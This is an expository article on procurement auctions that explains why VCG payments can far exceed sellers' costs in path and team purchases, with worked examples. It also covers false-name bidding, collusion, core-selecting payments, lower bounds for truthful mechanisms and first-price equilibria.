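# Why VCG payments can be impractically high in procurement, and two remedies: frugal mechanisms and budget-feasible mechanisms

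## Buying from sellers whose costs are private

A procurement auction, or reverse auction, has one buyer and several competing sellers. Each seller has a cost, the least it would accept for supplying its part, which only that seller knows. Governments and companies buy a great deal this way. Deng, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization*, list uses including industrial purchasing, data acquisition and crowdsourced work, and note that these markets can involve thousands of vendors.

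The best-known design in the theory of such auctions is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Every seller does best by stating its true cost, and the buyer gets the job done at the lowest total cost to the sellers. But the buyer may have to pay many times that cost, so economists and computer scientists have looked for alternatives.

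### One contractor

Suppose a buyer needs a roof repaired and two firms can do the work, firm A at a cost of 70 and firm B at a cost of 100. The buyer knows neither cost. If the buyer collects sealed bids, hires the lower bidder and pays it what it bid, firm A makes no profit by bidding its true cost of 70. It should bid higher, ideally just under B's bid, which it has to guess. If A bids 115 and B bids 110, the buyer hires the firm with the higher cost. Archer (2004), in *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents*, points out that a buyer who pays sellers their own bids can expect them to exaggerate their costs but cannot predict by how much.

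William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed that the lowest bidder still get the job but be paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose firm A's cost is again 70. If B bids 100, A wins with any bid below 100 and is paid 100, for a profit of 30, while any bid above 100 loses the job. If B bids 60, A can win only by bidding below 60, and would then be paid 60 for work that costs it 70. A bid of 70 wins whenever winning is profitable and loses whenever it is not, so A has no reason to bid anything else or to guess what B will bid.

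### A team

Many jobs need several sellers at once. In the standard example, a buyer wants to send a shipment or a data packet across a network from a point s to a point t, and a different firm owns each link. The links are worthless to the buyer unless they form a complete path.

A *feasible set* is a group of sellers who together can do the whole job, such as the owners of the links along one route from s to t, or of a set of links that connects every point of a network. A seller who belongs to every feasible set has a monopoly. If all routes cross one bridge, the owner of the bridge can charge any price it likes, and auction design offers the buyer little help. Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, therefore consider only *monopoly-free* problems, in which no seller belongs to every feasible set, and most of the theory does the same.

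An auction is *truthful* if each seller does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others bid. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. An auction satisfies *voluntary participation* if an honest seller never makes a loss. The literature often calls these requirements incentive compatibility and individual rationality, respectively.

Requiring an auction to be truthful effectively rules out only auctions in which a seller's best bid depends on its rivals' bids. If each seller has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, the buyer can instead ask each seller for its cost and play that strategy on the seller's behalf. A seller who lied would only cause the buyer to play a worse strategy for it, so the new auction is truthful and has the same outcome as the original. This argument is called the *revelation principle*.

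### What truthfulness demands

An auction needs a rule for selecting winners and a rule for paying them. In a truthful auction, the selection rule determines the payments, so the buyer chooses only the selection rule. Archer's thesis gives a short proof.

When the other sellers' bids are fixed, a seller must receive the same payment for every winning bid. If a winning bid of 80 earned more than a winning bid of 70, a seller whose cost was 70 would misreport its cost as 80. The payment must likewise be the same for every losing bid. The seller's choice therefore depends only on its cost and on D, the extra money it receives for winning rather than losing. It wants to win if its cost is below D and to lose if its cost is above D.

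This forces the selection rule to be *monotone*, meaning that a winner who lowers its bid must still win if the other bids stay the same. Suppose the buyer with the leaking roof distrusts very low offers and rejects any bid below half of the rival's. With B at 100, firm A loses with a bid of 40 and wins with a bid of 80. Honest bidding is best for firm A at a cost of 80 only if D is at least 80, and at a cost of 40 only if D is at most 40. No payment meets both conditions, so a truthful auction cannot use this rule.

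With a monotone rule, each seller faces a cut-off, the highest bid with which it would still win. Let D be the difference between what a seller is paid for winning and for losing. An honest seller with a cost below the cut-off wins and must not prefer to lose, so D cannot be smaller than any such cost. An honest seller with a cost above the cut-off loses and must not prefer to win, so D cannot be larger than any such cost. D must therefore equal the cut-off. Voluntary participation prevents the buyer from charging losers, and a buyer trying to limit spending will not pay them, so each winner must receive exactly its cut-off, called its *threshold payment*. These payments are also enough to make honesty best, by the same argument as for Vickrey's rule, with the threshold in place of the rival's bid. The theory has to exclude monopolists because they win with any bid and so have no cut-off.

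In the roof example, the selection rule determines the payments. Suppose the buyer prefers firm A and hires B only if A's bid is more than 1.25 times B's. If A bids 70 and B bids 100, A wins and the buyer must pay it 125, the highest bid with which A could have won. If A bids 150 and B bids 100, B wins and the buyer must pay it 120, which is B's threshold because 150 is 1.25 times 120. If the buyer simply hired the lower bidder, it would pay A 100 in the first case and B 150 in the second. Favouring A therefore raises the payment to A and lowers the payment to B.

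### The VCG mechanism

When a buyer must complete a job, the VCG mechanism selects the feasible set of sellers with the lowest total bid and pays each winner its threshold. The selection is monotone because when a winner lowers its bid, the total for every set containing it falls by the same amount and the other totals don't change.

The thresholds have a simple formula. Write c_e for the cost of seller e and c(S) for the total cost of the sellers in a set S. Since sellers bid honestly, costs and bids coincide. Let S be the cheapest feasible set, let e be one of its members, and let T be the cheapest feasible set that does without e. Now let e raise its bid by some amount x. The total for S rises to c(S) + x, every other set containing e also rises by x, and T stays where it is. Seller e therefore keeps winning until c(S) + x reaches c(T), that is, until it has added c(T) − c(S) to its bid.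 Its payment is

p_e = c_e + c(T) − c(S).

The profit of e is c(T) − c(S), the amount by which the buyer's lowest cost would rise if e did not exist. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, which introduced the field to theoretical computer scientists, applied the mechanism to buying a path. They wrote the payment as the length of the shortest path that avoids e, minus the length of the shortest path when e costs nothing. This equals e's cost plus its profit, and it shows that e's own bid does not enter its price.

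When the buyer hires one contractor, S is the lowest bidder alone, so c(S) and c_e cancel. The payment is then c(T), the second-lowest bid, as in Vickrey's auction. Lecture slides by Cai, in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, have an example with a team. One route from s to t consists of three links that cost 1 each, and the only alternative is a single link that costs 10. The buyer takes the three links and pays each 1 + 10 − 3 = 8, or 24 in total for a route that costs 3.

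VCG is the only truthful auction that always selects the cheapest set of sellers, pays losers nothing and never leaves an honest seller with a loss. A buyer who wants to pay less than VCG while keeping honesty a dominant strategy must therefore sometimes select a set that is not the cheapest.

### Why economists like it and buyers may not

Under VCG, a seller needs no strategy and no research into its competitors or the wider market, which Vickrey counted among the main advantages of his rule. The buyer needs no prior estimate of the sellers' costs, not even a rough probability distribution. Immorlica, Karger and colleagues, in *First-Price Path Auctions*, add that the sellers need not bargain or communicate before their bids settle, and that the buyer ends up using the path with the lowest true cost.

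VCG has drawbacks besides high payments. Sellers who collude can sometimes gain by coordinating their lies, and for some jobs the cheapest set of sellers is very hard to compute. The computation is easy for paths, where Nisan and Ronen note that it is enough to rerun a standard shortest-path algorithm for each link on the chosen route.

Whether the price itself is a drawback depends on whose interests one counts. *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (Gkatzelis, McAfee and Paes Leme, 2025) sets out the usual accounting. The buyer's gain is v(W), the buyer's value for hiring the set W of winners, minus the payments. The sellers' gain is the payments minus their costs. The payments cancel when the two gains are added, so the total, called the social welfare, is v(W) minus the sellers' costs. An economist who judges an auction by social welfare has no reason to care whether the sellers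 receive 24 or 3. Karlin and colleagues describe this as the traditional view, in which the auctioneer is a central authority pursuing the common good and values money paid to a contractor as much as money kept in the treasury.

Vickrey himself was more concerned about the payments. In the same paper, he considered a public agency buying a divisible commodity, such as grain, and worked out payments that would lead each producer to report its costs honestly. These payments exceeded the competitive price. He doubted that anyone could justify the scheme in full, because taxes are costly to collect and cause distortions elsewhere. He also saw that the scheme would pay large suppliers better than small ones and so reward mergers. Both objections hold even for a government that does not mind enriching its suppliers.

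A private buyer's payments come straight out of its gain. Deng and colleagues observe that a buyer who risks paying more than the purchase is worth may prefer not to run the auction, so the welfare it would have produced is lost. VCG also does not generally minimize what the buyer pays. In a path auction, it guarantees picking the cheapest path, which Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz distinguish from keeping payments down in *Frugality in Path Auctions*.

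### Two other formats

In a *first-price auction*, the buyer selects the feasible set with the lowest total bid and pays each winner its own bid. This is the obvious procedure from the roof example, but it is not truthful, so we need a way to predict the bids. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no seller gains by changing its bid alone. Such an equilibrium may not exist. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of two parallel links with costs 1 and 2, where a tie goes to the costlier link. The owner of the cheaper link wants to bid just under 2, but for any bid below 2, a slightly higher one would still win. This problem is mostly technical, because it disappears if we ignore gains below some tiny amount, and the price is then close to 2. When the buyer hires a team, a first-price auction can cost much less than VCG, which makes it a natural benchmark for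 truthful auctions.

In a *descending clock auction* the buyer offers each seller a high price and then lowers the offers round by round, possibly at different rates for different sellers. A seller can accept its new price or leave. Leaving is final, as Gkatzelis and colleagues stress, even if the price the seller refused would have looked competitive in hindsight. When the offers stop falling, the remaining sellers win at their last prices. An honest seller stays in as long as the price covers its cost. If the two roofing firms get equal offers, B leaves when the price drops below 100 and A gets the job at about that price, as in Vickrey's auction. People seem to find this format easier than sealed bids. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites experiments in which participants often misreported their values in simple truthful sealed-bid auctions but followed their best strategy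 in clock auctions. Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, show that clock auctions, unlike Vickrey auctions, also resist collusion among groups of sellers and let the buyer adapt them to a spending limit.

A buyer who needs a complete route from s to t has to buy all of it, and wants to pay as little as possible without knowing the sellers' costs. The problem is different for a buyer with a fixed grant and a long list of useful things to buy, who can buy only some of them and wants the most value for the money. The payments, not just the sellers' costs, must then fit within the grant.

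## How VCG payments multiply with the size of the team

In Cai's example, a route of three links that cost 1 each beats a single link that costs 10, and VCG pays 24 for the route. That is more than twice the loser's cost, whereas when two roofing firms compete, the winner is paid exactly the loser's cost. The buyer pays more in Cai's example because the winner is a team.

VCG pays each owner 10 − 2 = 8, the most it could bid and still win if the other two bid their cost of 1. The three could not all bid 8, because their route would then cost 24 and the buyer would take the link that costs 10. Together, they can bid at most 7 above their total cost of 3 and still win. But VCG calculates each owner's payment as if the other two bid their cost, so it pays every owner the full 7 above cost, for a total of 3 + 3 × 7 = 24.

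### Two routes with no links in common

Suppose that only two routes lead from s to t and that they share no link. The cheaper route P has k links and a total cost of c(P), and the other route Q costs c(Q). Without any one of P's links, the buyer would have to use Q, so each owner on P receives its own cost plus c(Q) − c(P). Over the k links the owners' costs add up to c(P), which gives

total VCG payment = c(P) + k(c(Q) − c(P)).

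Removing any one link makes P unusable and eliminates its whole cost advantage over Q, so each of the k owners earns the full cost gap between the two paths as profit. The table applies the formula to a rival that costs 10.

| Links on the winning route | Total cost of the route | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |

In the top three rows only the number of owners changes, and the payment rises from 10 to 73. In the last row, three links cost 3 each instead of 1, and the buyer pays half as much as in Cai's example. Whenever the winning route has more than one owner, the buyer pays more if the winners' costs fall.

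*Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives the extreme case. One route has n links that cost nothing, and the other is a single link that costs 1. VCG pays 1 to each of the n owners, so the buyer spends n even though both routes together cost only 1.

### What keeps the payment down

The formula has two factors, the number of winners and the gap. If the two routes cost the same, the gap is zero and VCG pays any number of winners exactly their costs. A single winner receives no more than the other route's cost, even when the gap is wide.

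VCG payments also depend on how the competing links are arranged. Suppose the route from s to t has three stages, each with one link that costs 1 and a parallel link that costs 2. If a cheap link drops out, the buyer can replace it alone, at an extra cost of 1, so VCG pays each winner 2, for a total of 6. If the three more expensive links instead form a separate route that meets the cheap one only at s and t, losing any cheap link forces the buyer to switch to the whole rival route, at an extra cost of 3. VCG then pays each winner 1 + 3 = 4, for a total of 12.

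Some jobs always have this local kind of competition. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point of a network with no link to spare. If one link drops out, the network splits into two parts, and a single other link can reconnect them. VCG therefore pays each winner the cost of its cheapest single replacement. In Cai's example, the winning tree has three links that cost 1 each, and the remaining links, which form a rival tree, cost 10, 11 and 12. VCG pays 10 + 10 + 11 = 31, about ten times the winners' total cost but slightly less than the 33 that the rival tree costs. Cai proves that the total payment never exceeds the cost of the cheapest tree that shares no link with the winning one, because each winner can be paired with a different link of that rival tree that could replace it.

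By contrast, the payment can be very high for a link that is hard to replace. Suppose the alternative to the first link in the three-stage route costs 1,000 instead of 2. The owner of the first link then receives 1,000. The payment grows without limit as the alternative gets more expensive, which is why a monopolist can ask any price.

A buyer can protect itself against monopolists with a reserve, a cost above which it will not buy. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) added one to VCG for simulations in which some networks contained monopolies. A reserve of 10 works like an extra route from s to t that the buyer owns and that costs 10. It limits each owner's payment, but the total can still multiply with the size of the team. If the rival link in Cai's example disappeared and the buyer set a reserve of 10, VCG would still pay 8 to each of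 the three owners, or 24 for a job that the buyer values at 10.

### Paying less by shutting sellers out

If the gap between the routes drives up the payment, the buyer might pay less by closing it. With a second link that costs 10 added to Cai's example, VCG still pays 24, because the best alternative still costs 10. But if the buyer bars one of the three cheap links from the auction, the cheap route is no longer available, and the two links that cost 10 compete with each other. The buyer then pays 10, saving 14, even though the route it uses costs 10 to provide instead of 3.

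Elkind (2005), in *True Costs of Cheap Labor Are Hard to Measure*, worked out how much a buyer can save by barring links. Suppose one route has 98 free links and two others each have a single link that costs 1. VCG pays 98, but barring any one of the free links lowers the payment to 1. The savings can also be large when every link costs the same. With three separate routes of 10, 20 and 20 links, each link costing 1, VCG picks the short route and pays each of its 10 owners 1 + 10 = 11, or 110 in all. If the buyer bars the short route, the two long ones tie and the buyer pays 20.

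When costs are fixed, deleting links can cut the VCG payment by at most a factor equal to the number of links on the cheapest route. Take the winning link whose removal would raise the cost of the cheapest route most, and let t be the cost of the cheapest route without it. On the full network, VCG pays each winner at most t. On any reduced network, the buyer pays at least t in total. If the new winning route avoids that link, the route itself costs at least t. If it uses the link, the link's owner earns a profit equal to the difference between the route's cost and the cost of the cheapest detour around the link. The total payment is then at least the cost of that detour, which is at least t.

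Elkind proved that finding the best deletions is NP-hard, so no fast method can always do it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The proof takes any network in which every link costs 1, attaches to its end a long chain of links that the buyer also needs, and adds a separate rival route. If the route through the network and the chain is cheaper than the rival, every link in the chain is paid the difference on top of its cost. If the rival is cheaper, every link on the rival is paid the difference instead. The buyer therefore pays the minimum only if it can delete links from the original network until the shortest remaining route has exactly the length that makes the two sides tie. Deciding whether a network contains a path of a prescribed length is a well-known NP-hard problem.

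An approximate answer is also hard to get. The ceiling on savings means that a buyer who deletes no links already pays at most k times the minimum achievable by deletion, where k is the number of links on the cheapest route. Elkind showed that a fast algorithm cannot be expected to guarantee much better than that on general networks, and that even deciding whether any deletion would help is NP-hard. The one encouraging result is Elkind's algorithm for series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. It finds the best deletions quickly if the costs are known and are small whole numbers.

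The buyer must also decide whom to exclude before it sees the bids. A rule that excluded a route because its owners bid too low would not be monotone. An owner could get back in by raising its bid, so honest bidding would no longer be best. Elkind's buyer therefore relies on prior knowledge of how likely each cost is. Knowing only the average costs isn't enough. Suppose two very long routes have equally many links. If every link costs 1/2, the routes tie, and a buyer who keeps only these two pays no more than the winning route's cost. If each link instead costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is the same, but the two totals will usually differ, and each of the many winners collects the difference. The buyer may then do better to keep some shorter routes in the auction. Elkind built a network on which any method that uses only averages must, in one of the two cases, overpay by a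 factor that grows as the fourth root of the network's size.

In first-price auctions, as under VCG, extra low-cost competition can raise the price, but the effect is milder. Chen and Karlin (2007), in *Cheap Labor Can Be Expensive*, found this by comparing a market's cheapest equilibrium with its cheapest equilibrium after some sellers are excluded. Chen, Elkind and Gravin (2009), in *Refining the Cost of Cheap Labor in Set System Auctions*, report that excluding sellers can reduce the buyer's payment by at most a factor of 2 for a single path, and not at all for a spanning tree. Under VCG, the possible saving on a path grows with the number of links.

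### One seller under several names

So far each link has had its own owner. If one firm owns all three cheap links in Cai's example, VCG treats the firm as a single seller and pays it the cost of the best route that uses none of its links. That cost is 10, so the firm makes a profit of 7. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *False-Name-Proof Mechanisms for Path Auctions in Social Networks* that the firm can earn more by registering under three names and entering each link separately. It still bids the true cost of 1 for each link, but now receives 8 for each, so it collects 24 and makes a profit of 21.

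Iwasaki and colleagues distinguish this trick from one in which the owner of a single link pretends that it is a chain of links. A firm with one link that costs 3, facing a rival at 10, should receive 10. If it persuades the buyer that the link is ten links with ten owners, the formula gives it 73, and inventing more links would raise the payment further. This works only if the buyer does not know the network well enough to notice.

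The same arithmetic discourages useful mergers. Three separate owners earn 21 between them. If they merged openly, they would receive 10, so they would be worse off even if the merger let them do the work at no cost. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, describes the same bias in auctions where the bidders are buyers. Vickrey worried that his scheme would reward mergers, but he was considering large suppliers of one commodity, who compete with each other. The incentive reverses for the links of a route because the buyer needs all of them together.

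A buyer cannot fix this and still always get the cheapest path. Iwasaki and colleagues cite a proof by Du, Sami and Shi that when sellers may own several links, no mechanism that always buys the cheapest path is *false-name-proof*, meaning that honest bidding under one's own name is always a best strategy. A false-name-proof mechanism must be truthful, and a truthful mechanism that buys the cheapest path and pays losers nothing has to be VCG. In Cai's example, VCG pays three owners 24 in total but pays a single owner of the same links only 10, so the single owner gains by posing as three.

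Iwasaki and colleagues therefore gave up always choosing the cheapest route. In one of their mechanisms, the buyer sets a reserve r and adds a surcharge to each route that depends on its number of owners: nothing for one owner, r/2 for two, 3r/4 for three, and so on towards r. The buyer picks the route with the lowest total and pays each owner its threshold. In their example, a firm owns both links of a route, each with a cost of 1, the rival route costs 8, and r is 10. The firm receives 8 if it bids under its own name. If it bids under two names, the surcharge of 5 lowers each name's threshold to 2, so the firm receives only 4, whereas plain VCG would have paid it 14. The total payment also never exceeds r.

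The surcharge also applies to honest teams. With the same reserve, the three separate owners in Cai's example would face a surcharge of 7.5. This would raise their route's total from 3 to 10.5, so the buyer would take the single link that costs 10 instead. In simulations on random networks of 40 points, the mechanism produced on average about 80 percent of the social welfare of VCG with the same reserve.

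The same paper gives a mechanism that always buys a route and protects against invented links, as long as each seller really owns just one link. It doubles a route's total bid for every owner beyond the first. With n sellers, its payments can reach about 2ⁿ times a fair benchmark, and Iwasaki and colleagues prove that every false-name-proof mechanism has a worst case of that order. They left open whether any mechanism can always buy a route at a finite price and also protect against owners who split several links among different names.

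### Sellers who agree on their bids

Truthfulness protects the buyer against a seller who lies alone, but not against sellers who lie together. Under VCG, a winner's own bid does not affect its price, but a lower bid from one member of a team raises the thresholds of all the others. If the three owners in Cai's example all bid 0, each receives 10, and the buyer pays 30 instead of 24.

*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from electricity markets. An operator needs 800 megawatts. Two suppliers can provide 400 each, at costs of 100 and 400, and a third can provide all 800 at a cost of 600. With honest bids, the two small suppliers win, and VCG pays them 200 and 500. If both agree to bid 0, each receives 600. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because as long as the other bids 0, it is paid 600 whether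 it bids 0 or its true cost.

A firm that would lose under honest bidding can use the same method. Suppose the 600 supplier's only competitor is a firm that could provide the 800 megawatts at a cost of 700. If both bid honestly, the cheaper supplier wins and is paid 700. But if the competitor enters as two firms that each offer 400 megawatts for nothing, it wins, collects 1,200 and makes a profit of 500. The buyer pays 500 more, and the firm with the higher cost does the work.

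Ausubel and Milgrom list these weaknesses among the reasons buyers and sellers rarely use VCG. In the auctions they study, the weaknesses disappear if each bidder adds less to the total gain when more of the other bidders are present. Bidders who can replace one another meet this condition, but the links of a path do not. In Cai's example, a cheap link adds nothing when the other two are missing and saves 7 when they are present.

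### Payments no rival group could undercut

In the electricity example, the operator pays 700 under VCG, although the large supplier would have done the whole job for anything above 600 and could fairly complain that it had a better offer. An outcome is in the *core* if no group of participants could do better by leaving the auction and dealing among themselves. For a path, this means that for every alternative route, the winners it would replace receive no more in total than the cost of the links replacing them. A *core-selecting* auction buys the cheapest path and chooses payments that satisfy all these limits.

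In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the cheapest route has two links that cost 1 each. A link that costs 3 could replace the first, and a direct link that costs 5 could replace both. VCG pays 3 for the first link and 4 for the second, a total of 7. Core payments are at most 3 for the first link and 5 for the two together.

Many payments meet these limits, including the winners' own bids, so a first-price auction is core-selecting too. To give the owners as little reason as possible to exaggerate their costs, Zhang and colleagues choose the largest total the core allows, then the division closest to the VCG payments. In this example, the payments are 2 and 3.

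Core payments never exceed VCG payments for any seller. They also limit what a seller can earn by bidding under false names. Whatever names the single owner of Cai's three links uses, the core limits its total payment to 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that among auctions that always buy the cheapest path, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which no bidder can earn more through false names than VCG would pay it under one name. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) extends the protection to collusion: a group of sellers who would lose with honest bids cannot all profit by bidding together, though this guarantee does not cover sellers who would have won anyway. According to Karaca and colleagues, governments have used variants of these rules to sell spectrum licences in the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

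The drawback of core payments is that honest bidding is no longer a best strategy. In the small case above, the owner of the first link receives 2 if everyone is honest. If it bids 3 instead, it still wins and receives 3. In general, when the others bid honestly, a seller's best bid is its VCG payment, and it gains the difference between its VCG payment and its core payment. The rule Zhang and colleagues use keeps the largest such gain as small as any core-selecting auction can.

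In tests of the rule on networks from Facebook, Google+, Twitter and Wikipedia, with costs drawn from the prices that microbloggers asked on an advertising platform, core payments averaged 8 to 20 percent less than VCG payments. But this calculation assumes honest bids. The best-placed seller could gain an average of 5 to 12 percent of the route's cost by exaggerating, so a buyer should expect to save less than these figures.

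When owners exaggerate their costs, the buyer can also miss the cheapest route. If both owners in the small case bid their VCG payments of 3 and 4, their route appears to cost 7, so the buyer chooses the direct link at 5 even though the owners' route actually costs less. A buyer who insists on honest bids can pay less than VCG only by sometimes choosing a more expensive path, and even then may overpay badly.

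## Why other truthful mechanisms can be forced to overpay too

A buyer can handicap one route and still get honest bids, but the buyer then pays less than under VCG for some costs and more for others. Suppose two separate routes, P and Q, have ten links each, and the buyer multiplies P's total bid by 1.5 before comparing it with Q's. If every link on P costs 1 and Q costs 20 in all, P wins. Any one owner on P could raise its bid by 3.33 before P's handicapped total reached 20, so each owner receives 4.33 and the buyer pays 43.33, compared with 110 under VCG. If the costs are swapped, Q wins, and any one of its owners could raise its bid by 20 before Q's total reached 30. Each owner then receives 21 and the buyer pays 210, compared with 110 under VCG.

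### Auctions that score each path

Archer and Tardos (2002), in *Frugal Path Mechanisms*, proved that no handicap of this kind helps in the worst case. They studied *min-function mechanisms*, which score every path and pick the lowest-scoring one. A path's score depends only on the bids along it and rises whenever one of them rises. VCG uses the total bid as the score. A buyer could instead multiply the total by a number that grows with the length of the path, hoping to hire fewer owners and so pay fewer profits. All these auctions are truthful, because a winning link that lowers its bid lowers only the scores of paths that contain it, so it still wins.

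The argument that they overpay uses two routes that share no link. A route's bids are *even* if its links all bid the same amount and the total is L. They are *bumped* if one link then raises its bid by ε, so that the total is L + ε. A route with ten links has ten bumped lists of bids, one for each link that could raise its bid.

Suppose that, of all the bumped lists for both routes, the one with the highest score belongs to Q. Let Q's links bid that list while P's links bid evenly. P wins because its even list scores lower than its bumped lists, none of which scores higher than Q's. Any one owner on P could raise its bid by ε without pushing P's score past Q's, so its threshold is at least ε above its cost. If P has k links, the buyer pays at least L + kε, which is what VCG pays when P costs L and Q costs L + ε.

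Archer and Tardos then showed that on many networks every truthful auction is a min-function mechanism, provided it meets four further conditions:

- The owners of a path can make it win by all bidding low enough.
- A link can make sure it loses by bidding high enough, if some path avoids it.
- A losing link that raises its bid does not change the winner.
- A tie ends as soon as the winning path asks for more or its rival for less.

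If the network has a direct link from s to t, for instance, the score of any other path is the highest bid at which the direct link would still beat it. Archer and Tardos proved the result for every network with such a link, and for every network consisting of a connected part that contains s and t plus two other routes that touch it only at s and t. This implies high payments on any network with three routes that meet only at s and t, because if all other links bid high enough, only those three routes matter.

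Truthful auctions don't have to meet these conditions. Suppose three firms offer the same service, and the buyer picks the cheaper of the first two unless their bids total more than six times the third firm's bid. In that case, the lowest of the three bids wins. With bids of 2, 3 and 1, the first firm wins. If the second firm raises its bid to 5, the third firm wins. A losing firm has changed the winner by changing its bid, which breaks the third condition, yet no firm can gain by lying.

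On a network with only two routes, an auction can meet all four conditions even though no scores can describe how it picks the winner. Suppose each route has two links, with bids x₁ and x₂ on P and y₁ and y₂ on Q, and P wins if x₁/(y₁ + y₂/2) + x₂/(y₁/2 + y₂) is at most 1, while Q wins otherwise. Then P bidding (2, 0.2) beats Q bidding (2, 1), which beats P bidding (0.2, 2), which beats Q bidding (1, 2), which beats P bidding (2, 0.2). No set of scores can produce this cycle, so the argument from the highest score fails.

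### The proof for every truthful auction

In 2004, Elkind and colleagues found an argument that does not need the four conditions. They assumed only that the auction is truthful, honest sellers never lose money, losers receive nothing, and the buyer must buy some path.

Let P have n₁ links and Q have n₂, so that P has n₁ bumped lists and Q has n₂. The auction must pick a winner for each of the n₁n₂ pairings of one of P's bumped lists with one of Q's. Each pairing has one loser, so the n₁ + n₂ lists lose n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times on average, and at least one list loses at least that many times. Suppose it is one of Q's lists, and that it loses to t of P's.

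Now let Q's links keep bidding that list, but let P's links all bid evenly. Compared with a bumped list that beat Q's, one link on P has lowered its bid. In a truthful auction a winner who lowers its bid still wins, so this link wins, and the rest of P wins with it. The routes now cost L and L + ε. Every owner on P receives at least its cost. In addition, t of the owners could each have bid ε more and still won, since those are the bumped lists that beat Q's, so each of these owners receives at least ε above its cost. The total is at least L + tε, and therefore

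payment ≥ L + ε · n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

If the list that loses most often belongs to P, the same argument works with the routes exchanged.

Suppose n₁ = n₂ = 10, L = 10 and ε = 10. An even bid is then 1 per link, and a bumped link bids 11. There are 20 bumped lists and 100 contests between them, so some list loses at least five times. Five owners on the winning route must then receive at least 11 each, and the other five at least 1 each. The mechanism therefore pays at least 60 for a route that costs 10, when the rival route costs 20. VCG would pay 110.

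The fraction n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is at least half the length of the shorter route, so the buyer's excess payment grows with the size of the team even if the rival costs hardly more. If each route has 1,000 links and the routes cost 10 and 11, then for any truthful auction, some arrangement of the costs makes the buyer pay at least 510. Dropping the four conditions roughly halves the bound when the routes are equally long. Archer and Tardos's bound would be 1,010 here. By the revelation principle, the weaker bound also applies to any auction in which each seller has a dominant strategy, even if that strategy isn't to bid its cost.

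Picking a truthful rule at random doesn't help the buyer either. In the example with ten links, each rule produces 100 losses among the 20 lists, so the expected losses also add up to 100, and some list has at least five expected losses. When one route bids that list and the other bids evenly, the expected payment is at least 60.

Elkind and colleagues prove that on any network with two routes that meet only at s and t, however many other links it has, every truthful auction can be made to pay at least L + ½ min(n₁, n₂) ε. Giving the other links very high costs doesn't always keep the auction from using them, because a truthful auction may pick expensive links anyway.

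The theorem does not apply when the buyer can decline to buy. The auction designed by Iwasaki and colleagues keeps the total payment below a reserve price by sometimes buying no route.

### Paying sellers what they bid

The buyer could instead give up truthfulness and run a first-price auction. In the ten-link example, the owners on the cheaper route could submit bids totaling just under 20 and still win, so the buyer would pay about 20 instead of 60 or 110. This depends on the sellers settling on such bids.

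*First-Price Procurement Auctions*, by Immorlica, Karger and colleagues, gives an example in which a first-price auction can also overpay. Firm A can do a job alone at a cost of 1. Firms B and C can do it together at a cost of 2 each, and firm D can do it alone at a cost of 6. Suppose A bids just under 6 and the others bid 6. Neither B nor C can win by cutting its own bid, because the other's bid of 6 is already above A's. D would lose money if it bid below 6. No firm can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its bid alone, so these bids are an approximate equilibrium. The buyer pays almost 6, although B and C would do the job for anything above 4.

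B and C could win by both bidding just under 3. The paper therefore looks at *strong* equilibria, in which no group of sellers can change its bids so that every member gains at least ε. One always exists if the auction breaks ties by a fixed rule. In this equilibrium, the losers bid their costs, and the winners bid as high as they can without losing to a competing team. If the auction breaks ties by tossing a coin, there may be none. For example, two firms with costs of zero can always both gain by bidding the same amount, a little more than double the higher of their current bids.

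In a strong equilibrium, the buyer pays at most about

c(2) − c(1),

where c(1) is the cost of the cheapest path and c(2) is the total cost of the cheapest pair of routes that share no link. The exact bound adds ε for every link in the network. In the ten-link example it gives 30 − 10 = 20, the cost of the rival route.

The proof compares the winning path W with that cheapest pair. No path has a lower total bid than W, and one of the pair's two routes has at most half of the pair's total bid, so twice W's bid is at most the pair's bid. After cancelling the links they share, W's total bid is at most the bids of the pair's other links minus the bids of W's other links. In a strong equilibrium, one can treat the losing links as bidding within ε of their costs, since otherwise some of them could undercut the winners together. The winning links bid at least their costs. W's total bid is therefore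 at most c(2) minus the cost of W, plus the small terms. Since W costs at least c(1), this is at most c(2) − c(1) plus the small terms.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that VCG never pays less than c(2) − c(1), so a first-price auction in strong equilibrium costs at most slightly more than VCG and often much less. In the earlier three-stage example, VCG paid 6 or 12, depending on how the expensive links were arranged. The first-price bound is 9 − 3 = 6 either way.

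### What the buyer gives up

These equilibria require the sellers to know one another's costs and to coordinate. Immorlica and colleagues point out that if B and C in the four-firm example don't know how low the other can bid without a loss, neither may want to lower its bid first. They regard much of VCG's premium as payment for sparing sellers this bargaining and for letting uninformed sellers do as well as informed ones.

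They also design an auction that needs less coordination. It almost always buys the path with the lowest total bid, but with a small probability it buys some other path, and it pays every link a small bonus that depends on the bids. The bonus alone would tempt losing links to bid below cost. The random choice counteracts this, because any link it selects has to carry the traffic and bear the cost. With both in place, a losing link's best bid is its true cost, so B and C would each lower their bid to 2 without any agreement. The buyer can make the extra expense as small as it likes, but needs to know an upper limit on the bids.

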